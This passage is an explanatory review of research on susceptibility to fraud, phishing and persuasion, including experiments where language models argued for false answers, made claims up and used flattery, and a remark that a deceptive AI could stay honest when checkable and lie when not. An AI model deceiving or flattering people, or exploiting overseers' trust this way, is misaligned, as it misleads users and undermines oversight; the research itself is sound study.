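Comparing fraud victims with the general public mostly shows who invests, because people who know nothing about shares seldom take calls about them. It doesn't show that financial literacy makes people gullible about investments. For *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), Deliema, Shadel and colleagues made a better comparison by surveying 214 victims and 813 other investors. Victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded shares more often and bought more investments through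 unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars, but were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew. Most of these differences concern the first two steps, because people who attend more of these seminars, for example, meet more fraudsters.

The brain-imaging study *Individual differences in susceptibility to investment fraud* (2014) compared victims with non-victims. The two groups were generally similar in cognitive ability and did not differ in working memory, numeracy or verbal ability.

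Confidence may affect vulnerability to fraud more than knowledge does. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* reports that people who overestimated their financial knowledge were more likely to have been victims. This overconfidence is narrower than the bias blind spot. The paper also reports that victims became more willing to take financial risks than similar people who had not been defrauded. Traits found in surveys of past victims may therefore partly be effects of the fraud.

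Fraudsters also do much of their persuading without argument. According to the Stanford review, researchers coded 1,112 attempts at influence in 128 transcripts of undercover recordings. The most common tactic, used 249 times, was "phantom fixation", which means tempting the victim with the prospect of wealth. People who badly want a promise to be true have a motive to check it less carefully, and in the research on myside bias, ability did little to counteract such motives.

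### Conscript test scores and two investment frauds

Some of the best evidence on ability comes from Finland and Sweden, where researchers can link men's test scores from military service to records of who invested in a fraud. The men took the tests in early adulthood, so their scores don't reflect decline in old age or any effect of the fraud on its victims.

*Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) studied Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Wincapita claimed to earn several hundred percent every six months, at first by betting on sport and later by trading currencies, but it never made a trade. More than 10,000 people invested over €100 million in total. They included a former head of the Finnish armed forces, university professors, doctors and professional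 investment advisers.

Police interviewed 3,093 of the investors, and Knüpfer and colleagues found test scores for 1,044 of them. The test had 120 questions on mathematics, verbal ability and logical reasoning. Scores are given in standard deviations from the average for conscripts of the same year.

| Comparison group | Its average score | Wincapita investors' average score |
|---|---|---|
| All men with test scores | 0.00 | 0.04 |
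| Men with ordinary investments | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Men similar in age, income, work and investments | 0.11 | 0.03 |

(The last row covers only the investors for whom the researchers could find a close match.)

The investors were about as able as the average man but clearly less able than men who owned ordinary shares and funds. The comparison with share and fund owners comes closest to isolating judgment, because it removes much of the difference in exposure. It suggests that ability gave a little protection. If the relation were linear, each additional standard deviation of ability would have lowered the odds of joining by roughly a tenth.

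However, men of average ability were the most likely to join, even after Knüpfer and colleagues controlled for income. They suggest that men of higher ability were better at detecting the fraud, while men of lower ability may have been less willing to take financial risks. McGuire predicted a similar inverted U for persuasion, but he expected the least able to resist because they would not understand the message.

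Able people could also have joined knowing it was a fraud, hoping to get out before the collapse. Knüpfer and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Finnish law made investors hand over any profit to the state. A more serious problem is that the police interviewed fewer than a third of the investors. Over half of those interviewed had contacted the police themselves, and people who come forward may differ in ability from those who don't.

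The Swedish results give more support to the idea that cognitive ability protects people. Malisa, Hagen and Nystedt (2025), in *Cognitive ability and financial fraud victimization*, studied people who had chosen funds in the public pension system from companies that the authorities later expelled for misconduct, which in some cases led to prison sentences. The higher a man's test score, the less likely he was to have invested with these companies, and the relation was strong and nearly linear. Verbal skill was especially important. Malisa and colleagues also checked that the result did not just reflect a general tendency of less able savers to end up in poor funds.

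The two countries may differ because of the first two steps. Joining Wincapita required spare money, a willingness to take risks and a personal invitation from an existing member. Swedish workers pay into the pension system whether or not they are interested in investing, so ability has less influence on who is exposed, and its effect on judgment is easier to see. *Pensions, retirement behaviour and financial fraud victimisation*, Malisa's doctoral thesis, also reports that people in the fraudulent funds were more likely than others to use financial advisers, some of whom had steered them into those funds. Many victims had probably judged only the adviser and not the fund.

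The thesis also reports that more able investors in these funds were more likely than others to leave after the fraud became public, but not before. They were apparently no better at noticing that something was wrong once they had invested. They were better at acting on a public warning, which fits the finding by Hutmacher and colleagues that people who reason better respond more to corrections. *Financial fraud and individual investment behavior* (Hagen and Malisa, 2022) found that two-thirds of the savers in one large scandal left their money where it was even after the fraud became public.

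*Decision-making and vulnerability in a pyramid scheme fraud* gives another example of people using an ability only when prompted. Researchers simulated a pyramid scheme and reminded some of their 452 participants to think carefully about the odds of winning or losing. The reminder seemed to make people less likely to join, but only if they had high cognitive ability or some education beyond secondary school. The others may have been just as willing to consider the odds but less able to work them out.

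### A staged call from a fake agency

Impersonation scams can reach anyone with a telephone, including people with no interest in investing. In late 2021 researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and used it to contact 644 older people around Chicago, whose average age was 86. The researchers already had their cognitive test scores because all of them belonged to a long-running study of ageing. They sent letters, emailed the people whose email addresses they had, and had a live agent phone each person up to twice. The agent mentioned suspicious activity on the person's retirement benefits and asked for personal information.

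Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, sorted people by their responses on the phone. They counted anyone who talked to the agent without showing suspicion as deceived, and nearly three-quarters of this group gave personal information.

| | No contact | Sceptical | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
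| Average cognitive score | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Financial literacy questions correct | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| Had dementia | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |

About half of those who spoke to the agent fell for the story. The sceptics had the highest cognitive scores, but they clearly outscored only the people who never picked up the phone. Their lead over the deceived people, which matters more here, was small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, a randomly chosen sceptic would outscore a randomly chosen deceived person about 57 times in 100. The two groups differed more clearly in financial literacy and in their scores on a scam-awareness questionnaire.

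Dementia accounted for some of this difference. When Yu and colleagues excluded the 82 people with dementia, the sceptics still had the highest average scores for cognition and financial literacy, but neither difference was statistically significant. The deceived people still had the lowest scam awareness. For people in their eighties without dementia, knowing about scams seems to have mattered at least as much as intelligence. Simply not answering, which takes no intelligence, protected more than two-thirds of the whole group.

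The scam was probably easier to spot because it used a made-up agency instead of the name of a real one. On the other hand, giving an official-sounding caller some personal details is a much smaller step than sending money, and the researchers could not ethically test whether people would send money.

### Ability and decline in old age

Most other research that measures ability rather than education also concerns older people. Patricia Boyle and colleagues gave the same group of Chicago residents a short questionnaire on susceptibility to scams. Susceptibility correlated at −0.30 with overall cognition, according to *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review. That is a moderate correlation, but the questionnaire measures what people report about themselves rather than whether a fraudster can fool them.

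Cognition at 80 depends on how able a person was at 40 and how much they have lost since. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* separates the two with repeated tests. Among people without dementia, those whose scores had fallen faster were more susceptible to scams, even when they had started at the same level. Declining one standard deviation faster made about as much difference as being five years older. So part of the correlation between cognition and susceptibility in old age reflects decline, and that part is little evidence of whether a clever 40-year-old is safer than an average one.

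Cognitive decline may also be dangerous because people don't notice it. Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2013) found in *Aging, Financial Literacy, and Fraud* that people whose cognition declined became less financially literate and less self-confident in general, but no less confident about managing their own money.

The relation may even reverse among people who are already impaired. A Japanese study, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, found that among older people with cognitive decline, those who functioned better were more vulnerable to scams. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests a reason. People who feel their memory slipping but still live independently can make complicated financial decisions unsupervised, whereas people with more serious impairments often have a relative who handles the bills. This explanation is tentative because the differences in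 scam susceptibility between that study's groups were not statistically significant.

The clearest result for healthy older people comes from a test of detection alone. In *The relevance of cognitive abilities in fraud detection*, Zhang, Charness and Boot (2023) asked 230 cognitively normal people, with an average age of 72, to rate how fraudulent ten short scenarios seemed. Only some of the scenarios described frauds, and the researchers calculated how well each person told them from the rest (d′). General cognitive ability explained 13% of the variation in this score, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. With that correlation, about 62 of every 100 people in the top half for ability would also be in the top half for detecting fraud, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

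This relation is somewhat stronger than the one Pennycook and Rand found between reflection and judging headlines, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues combined several tests, which reduces measurement error. It is also stronger than the relation between ability and real losses in the Finnish fraud. We would expect this from the four steps, since participants in a detection experiment have already been targeted, are paying attention, and have been told to look for fraud.

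There is little comparable evidence on younger people. In *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,764 people aged 18 to 25, of whom 47.6% said they had lost money to fraud in the past five years. Another 26.9% had encountered fraud without losing money. Those who had lost money reported worse working memory and more trouble controlling impulses than either of the other groups. But these were self-ratings of statements such as "I have difficulty remembering lengthy instructions", and people who have lost money to fraud may well rate themselves more harshly. The researchers also recruited through social media advertisements, so the 47.6% figure may not hold for young Taiwanese in general.

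### Victims who don't know or don't tell

Surveys can count only the victims who realize what happened and are willing to admit it. People may keep quiet out of shame, or because they fear their families will take over their finances. In the Chicago experiment, 6.7% of the people who fell for the fake agency said they had been fraud victims before, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics. The difference could be due to chance, or people who spot frauds easily could also be better at recognizing when they have been defrauded.

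Differences in reporting could hide the effect of ability altogether. Suppose that 5% of able people and 10% of less able people fall victim to fraud, but that 80% of the able victims notice and report it, compared with 40% of the less able victims. A survey would find that 4% of each group were victims. Shame could instead make ability look more protective than it is, if able people find it more embarrassing to admit being fooled.

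The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, asks people whether they have been a victim of fraud in the past five years. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, by Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), reports that the share who said yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The question's wording adds to the uncertainty because, as they point out, some people may have counted failed attempts. They also found that neither education nor income predicted later fraud, but only 19 of the 304 people in that analysis reported any, far too few to rule out an effect.

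Long-running studies also lose participants. Of the 1,292 members of the Chicago group who had completed the necessary assessments, 521 had died before the fake agency made its first call. The survivors averaged 16 years of education, which is a lot for Americans of their generation. Fraud victims tend to have worse health and die earlier, so the people fraud harmed most may be missing from such samples.

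### Phishing at work

Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a dangerous link or revealing a password. Employers can send fake ones and count the clicks, so researchers don't have to rely on victims' accounts. But employers rarely give their staff intelligence tests.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Age and computer skills both predicted who fell for them, according to a summary in *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023). The most vulnerable employees used a computer every day, but only for repetitive tasks in specialized software, so frequent computer use alone evidently doesn't teach people to recognize a suspicious email.

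In one of the smaller studies that measured ability, researchers in Florida recruited adults for a project on how well people "understand themselves and others", then sent them phishing emails without warning. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reports that vulnerability was linked to older age, lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, all in combination. This again suggests that cognitive decline may explain the result as much as lifelong ability does.

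Teaching people about phishing has not reliably protected them from it. In Lain and colleagues' study, some employees who fell for a fake email immediately saw a training page, a common practice known as embedded training. This did not make them more resistant and may have made them more susceptible. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that such training can leave employees confused or overconfident. Any benefit came from being reminded that phishing exists, not from the training material, which few employees read. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, and only secondarily because they don't know enough.

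If attention is the problem, higher ability will protect people less over many emails than on a single one. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking on each phishing email has about a 39% chance of clicking on at least one of 50. Someone half as likely to click each time still has a 22% chance. An overseer who reviews thousands of an AI system's answers is in a similar position if one bad approval can do serious harm.

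In Lain and colleagues' study, warnings on suspicious emails and a system that let employees report emails they distrusted were both effective, without making anyone a better judge of emails. Reporting works because a company needs only a few alert people to protect everyone else. If 100 people receive a fake email and each independently has just a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will do so is more than 99%.

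Phishing emails written by AI systems can deceive people as often as those written by human experts. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those sent AI-written emails clicked a link, as did the same share of those sent emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked in a comparison group that received ordinary spam. In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The lower figure doesn't show that older people are harder to fool, because the emails and recruitment methods differed. Neither test compared people of different cognitive ability, so it remains unknown how much of able people's advantage in spotting ordinary fraud would hold for AI-written emails.

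## Who is persuaded by language models

Unlike a phishing email, a language model can now hold a whole conversation with a suspicious reader, answering objections, supplying figures and trying again. Experiments show that language models persuade people very effectively, but provide much less evidence about which people they persuade, because researchers have mostly designed these experiments to compare persuaders rather than listeners.

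### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

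Compared with the control group, people who talked to randomly recruited members of the public moved 4.7 points towards the persuader's position. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved people 7.2 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems moved people about 13 points in that experiment, 4.6 points more than the debaters, and about 14 points in the first two experiments combined. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

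Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI's lead over humans depended on 14 demographic, political and psychological traits of the listener. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two mattered. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps because they could move further towards it. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for those who knew more.

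Each of these figures is the difference between two effects, and the same difference can arise in more than one way, so the figures alone don't establish that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion. The next table shows two possibilities. The last column comes from the experiments, and the rest is invented.

| Possibility | Listener | Moved by AI | Moved by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
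| Knowledge protects against AI | Less informed | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| | Better informed | 11.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Knowledge helps human persuaders | Less informed | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| | Better informed | 13.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

The traits that made no difference to AI's lead over human persuaders are just as hard to interpret. If more reflective people moved three points less whether they talked to an AI or a human, AI's lead would be the same for them as for everyone else, and reflection would look irrelevant. The tests do show that AI's lead was not confined to one gullible group, since it was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined.

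### Claim density

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had since received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasiveness.

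That 89% describes averages for a handful of groups, and individual conversations are much less predictable. The limit also changed how long the messages were and how fast they arrived, so the experiment can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. Still, people who talked to the slower AI rated it lower mostly for making weaker arguments and teaching them less, which suggests that the information mattered.

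Intelligence may be a poor defence against this method. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a person has about 23 seconds to read, assess and answer each one. An intelligent reader may notice when two claims contradict each other, but can't tell by reasoning alone whether a hospital's waiting list grew by 8% or 18%. Someone who can follow all 37 claims may be more impressed than someone who gives up after ten.

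Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims against the web, and found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Mistakes by the automated checker would weaken this correlation, and people can doubt a claim without thinking that anyone lied. A correlation this close to zero could also hide a minority of listeners who did notice. Still, it makes it unlikely that most people screen out falsehoods as they read.

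According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people change without much thought soon drift back. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk considerably but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. If the AI systems had simply overwhelmed people, their effect should have faded faster. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it is evidence against dismissing the original shifts as inattention or politeness.

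In a 2025 Science paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported that methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, nearly 77,000 British people took part, and supplying a lot of information persuaded people more effectively than personal tailoring or psychological tricks. A developer who trains a model only to persuade may therefore produce sophistry without intending to deceive anyone.

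Strong party loyalties did not prevent persuasion either. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a 2025 Nature study by Lin and colleagues that tested conversations with AI about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted people's preferences between candidates, even though a preferred candidate is one of the clearest signs of group membership in politics.

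### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Policy proposals have no correct answer, so these results can't show whether listeners were wise to change their minds. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. Each participant answered ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts, while chatting with a partner. The partner was another person for 354 participants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, for another 354. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid participants for correct answers and human partners for successful persuasion.

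The table shows how often participants chose the answer their partner argued for. The last two columns give rough estimates of discernment and the acceptance threshold based on these averages, treating the partner's recommendation as the claim participants accept or reject.

| Partner | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 89% | 46% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
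| Human | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

People were more willing to follow Claude than to follow human partners, whatever it argued for, and were only slightly worse at telling its good advice from its bad. This is more encouraging than the results of the political experiments, but part of this discernment comes from knowing the answers. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will appear to follow truthful advice about it and will ignore false advice. Participants also became less willing to follow Claude as the quiz went on, which did not happen with human partners.

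People differed widely in how easily Claude misled them. Claude argued for the wrong answer on about five questions per person. If everyone had been equally easy to mislead, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in how often people followed its advice on these questions. The actual standard deviation was 32 points, which implies lasting differences between people with a standard deviation of roughly 21 points. On that estimate, a fairly susceptible person would follow Claude's wrong advice two times in three, and a fairly resistant person one time in four. Ability might explain part of this difference, but so might knowing more trivia or distrusting strangers.

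### Advisers that are always wrong

People usually consult the same chatbot many times, so they have a chance to learn how much to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half the questions right, as the researchers had intended.

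They then discussed five of the questions with a language model acting as an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

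The next table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

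The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because it assigned feedback at random. On its fifth question, the adviser always argued for a false answer after the participant had chosen the correct one, with an average confidence of 95%. The table leaves out participants who saw only a one-line hint. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still talked 48% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 38% for an adviser that had been right on all four. The difference could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was the one that participants were least sure about, so many might have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have done so in the first experiment.

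Feedback protected people against a bad adviser, cutting its success rate from 48% to 21%. But when the adviser had a good record, feedback made people easier to deceive. With feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% without it.

The 67% who deferred to the adviser had just seen it give four right answers out of four, and had learned that they themselves had been confidently wrong on two of those questions. Across the whole set of questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Anyone who reasoned well from that evidence would probably have deferred too. A deceptive AI system could exploit this by being honest whenever people can check its answers and lying when they can't. Greater intelligence would not obviously help, since trusting a good record is usually sensible.

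People without feedback noticed some of the errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the adviser won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted it on those questions were no more wary of it on the fifth. In the first experiment, 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times still took its advice on the fifth question, even with feedback. Afterwards, the same group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. The adviser had been told to mislead them, but they were about as likely to think that it had made honest mistakes.

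### Confidence, knowledge and truth

The true side of an argument had an advantage in these conversations only when listeners started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which the adviser's record could not have influenced the result. At 50% confidence, the adviser moved people from right to wrong about as easily as from wrong to right. At 90%, the adviser had an estimated 60% chance of persuading people who were right and a 77% chance of persuading people who were wrong. People who are confident and right presumably often know something that supports their answer, which helps them see flaws in the case against it. When the adviser gave a recommendation with no argument, the true side had no advantage, so discussion seems to help expose errors.

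People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. An overseer facing a difficult technical problem would be in a similar position, and might have no confident knowledge that would contradict a false argument.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with human advisers, and gave all participants feedback. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively. These figures correspond to discernment of about 0.83 for people advised by humans and 0.44 for people advised by GPT-5, although the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. Human advisers were less persuasive partly because many had to defend answers they thought were false, and did it badly.

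People who argued back sometimes got the older model, GPT-4.5, to concede. Across all four experiments, when a language model argued for a falsehood against someone who disagreed, it conceded in about one in nine conversations, and all of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 had conceded most often. A listener who can spot a contradiction gains less from pointing it out if the model just produces another argument.

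Flattery was the best predictor of success among the tactics Jones and colleagues examined. If the model flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person would eventually agree were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. If it did, the model persuaded people by manipulation as well as by argument.

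### Need for cognition and expertise

In the first three experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, with ten subscales. Only one, need for cognition, was reliably linked to resistance. Each additional standard deviation of this trait was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance that the adviser succeeded. The analysis was exploratory, and after correction for the ten subscales this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Need for cognition also predicted smaller shifts in confidence, and that result remained significant after correction.

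The effect of need for cognition, if real, is small. In the third experiment, feedback made people 27 points less likely to follow the bad adviser, a reduction about seven times as large. Need for cognition is only weakly related to intelligence, so each standard deviation of intelligence would lower the adviser's success by about 0.9 points through this trait. Intelligence could well do more by helping people understand the physics, but Jones and colleagues did not report a test of ability.

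Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more often right before the conversations, but they were not detectably harder to persuade. However, the participants were mostly psychology undergraduates, and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is little evidence about physicists. It also doesn't contradict the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues on knowledge of the issues, which concerned how much more persuasive AI was than humans.

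### Why finding no link is weak evidence

Researchers often report that a chatbot persuaded people equally well regardless of their education or experience with AI. In a small study, this usually means that the study could not have found a difference, not that nobody is protected.

If the true correlation between ability and being persuaded were −0.15, a study in which 100 people talk to a chatbot would fail to detect it about two times in three. If such a study found a correlation of exactly zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.20. A correlation of −0.20 would be nearly as strong as the 0.22 correlation between reflection and discernment in Pennycook and Rand's second study, while +0.20 would mean that able people are easier to persuade. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.15.

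Researchers would need even more participants if they had to compare the people who talked to the chatbot with a control group. Opinions also drift in a control group, and the drift might be related to ability, so the researchers would have to estimate the relation between ability and opinion change in both groups and subtract one from the other. The difference combines the errors of both estimates. With two groups of equal size, they would need about 1,400 people in total. They would need more if they used a crude measure of ability, such as a three-question test or years of schooling, because measurement error shrinks the correlation.

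In each of the three experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, the questionnaire's total score had only a weak and inconsistent relation to being persuaded. The relation became clear when they pooled all 671 participants. Someone who had seen only the first experiment, with 123 people, might have concluded that susceptibility to persuasion doesn't vary in any way a questionnaire can measure.

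Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people that conspiracy theories are true. If reflective people changed their minds more than others in the first kind of study, they might be responding to good evidence or to anything that looks like evidence. If the latter, they would also be easier to talk into a conspiracy theory. Even a large study can't distinguish these explanations unless the chatbot argues for falsehoods as well as truths.

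## Training people to resist manipulation, compared with ability

In the experiments with misleading advisers, learning the right answer after each conversation protected people much more than enjoying effortful thinking did. People rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary life, but lessons and warnings are easy to provide, and adults can take a lesson far more easily than they can become more intelligent. Most research on such training concerns false news, and tests of whether it works against persuasive chatbots are very recent.

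### How inoculation works

The best-known kind of training comes from William McGuire, who also devised the model of persuasion that separates understanding from yielding. In 1961 he suggested that weakened arguments could prepare people to resist persuasion, as a weakened germ in a vaccine prepares the body to resist infection. He tested the idea on beliefs that people had seldom heard questioned, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal.

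Inoculation first warns people that someone may attack their beliefs, which gives them a reason to prepare. They then meet a weakened version of the attack and read or work out a rebuttal. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that McGuire and later researchers found this more effective than giving people extra reasons for what they already believed. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments that the training had not covered.

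McGuire's method protects a belief whether or not it is true. A cult leader could tell members that outsiders will call the group a fraud, give them a weak version of the accusation, and rehearse the answer with them. This would make the members harder to persuade but leave them worse off. Used this way, inoculation helps people defend whatever they already think, as the sceptical view says intelligence does.

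Researchers who study false news use two kinds of inoculation. Fact-based inoculation describes a particular false claim in advance and explains what is wrong with it, so it helps only if the trainer can predict the claim. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a trick, such as the false dilemma, in which a speaker presents two options as if there were no others. People can apply this to claims nobody anticipated, including claims that favour their own side, but a manipulator can avoid the tricks the training covers.

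The online game *Bad News*, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden tested in 2019, teaches manipulation techniques by having people use them. Players build a following for a fake news site by choosing manipulative posts. They learn to impersonate an official source, stir up fear or anger, set groups against each other, invent a conspiracy, discredit critics and troll. Researchers ask people to rate the reliability of tweets before and after playing, and players rate tweets that use these techniques as less reliable afterward.

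### Better judgment or more suspicion

Lower ratings for misleading tweets don't show that players judge better. The game may only have made them more suspicious of all tweets, including true ones.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes an experiment in which playing *Bad News* made people readier to call tweets false but had little if any effect on how well they told true from false. Some of the change may not have been in what players believed, because they might simply have started using the rating scale differently. According to the paper, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found roughly the same result when they reanalysed five other inoculation experiments. For one of the five, they added three true tweets that participants had rated but that the original report had left out.

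Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with a combined 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious of news in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that these were the supporters' own experiments, so the result is not independent confirmation.

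The large number of participants could explain why Simchon and colleagues detected a gain in discernment that smaller analyses had missed, but not why the extra suspicion disappeared. The choice of test items may matter here. An experiment with only three true tweets gives a poor estimate of how people treat true news. And if every false item uses a trick from the training while the true items are plainly written, people who have learned only to spot the trick will appear to have learned to spot falsehood. Inoculation probably improves discernment on the kind of test its designers use.

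Training improves people's resistance to manipulation slightly. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations in sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true items than false ones. Only eight of the studies measured sharing discernment. At that size of gain, about 57 of every 100 trained people would do better than the average untrained person. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that focused on accuracy improved people's judgement by 0.11 standard deviations for false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It did not meaningfully help them judge true statements in favour of delay, or true or false statements in favour of action.

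### Recognizing manipulation and judging truth

People can learn to recognize manipulation without getting better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes five earlier studies, with 7,286 participants, of inoculation against emotional manipulation. Trained participants were better at identifying emotional manipulation, but they were no better at telling true claims from false ones unless they also received an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether a claim is accurate.

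This result makes sense, because emotional language is a weak sign of whether a headline is true. A report that a mother of three died after a hospital turned her away may be upsetting and correct, while a dry sentence about unemployment may contain an invented figure. Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines and rejects every emotional one. If 60 of the false headlines and 20 of the true ones are emotional, the reader rejects three times as many false headlines as true ones. If 40 of each kind are emotional, the reader rejects equal numbers of both, and so believes fewer headlines without getting better at telling true from false.

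Accuracy prompts also work without inoculation. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* reports 20 American experiments in which the prompts improved sharing decisions by making people less willing to share false headlines. The effect was strongest for the sets of headlines that people found hardest. A prompt teaches nothing, so people must already have had some unused ability to judge the headlines. Stanovich, West and Toplak similarly suggested that people who show myside bias often have the ability to set their beliefs aside but do not notice when they need to.

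### Field tests and fading

Most inoculation studies test people straight after the training, as 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis did. The studies are usually run in laboratories, but in one well-known exception, researchers bought YouTube advertising slots for 90-second videos about emotional language, false dilemmas and scapegoating. According to Komissarov, the videos reached about 5.4 million users for roughly five cents per view, and viewers were better at identifying manipulative content in later tests. The tests measured recognition of the techniques, so they don't show whether viewers also judged truth better.

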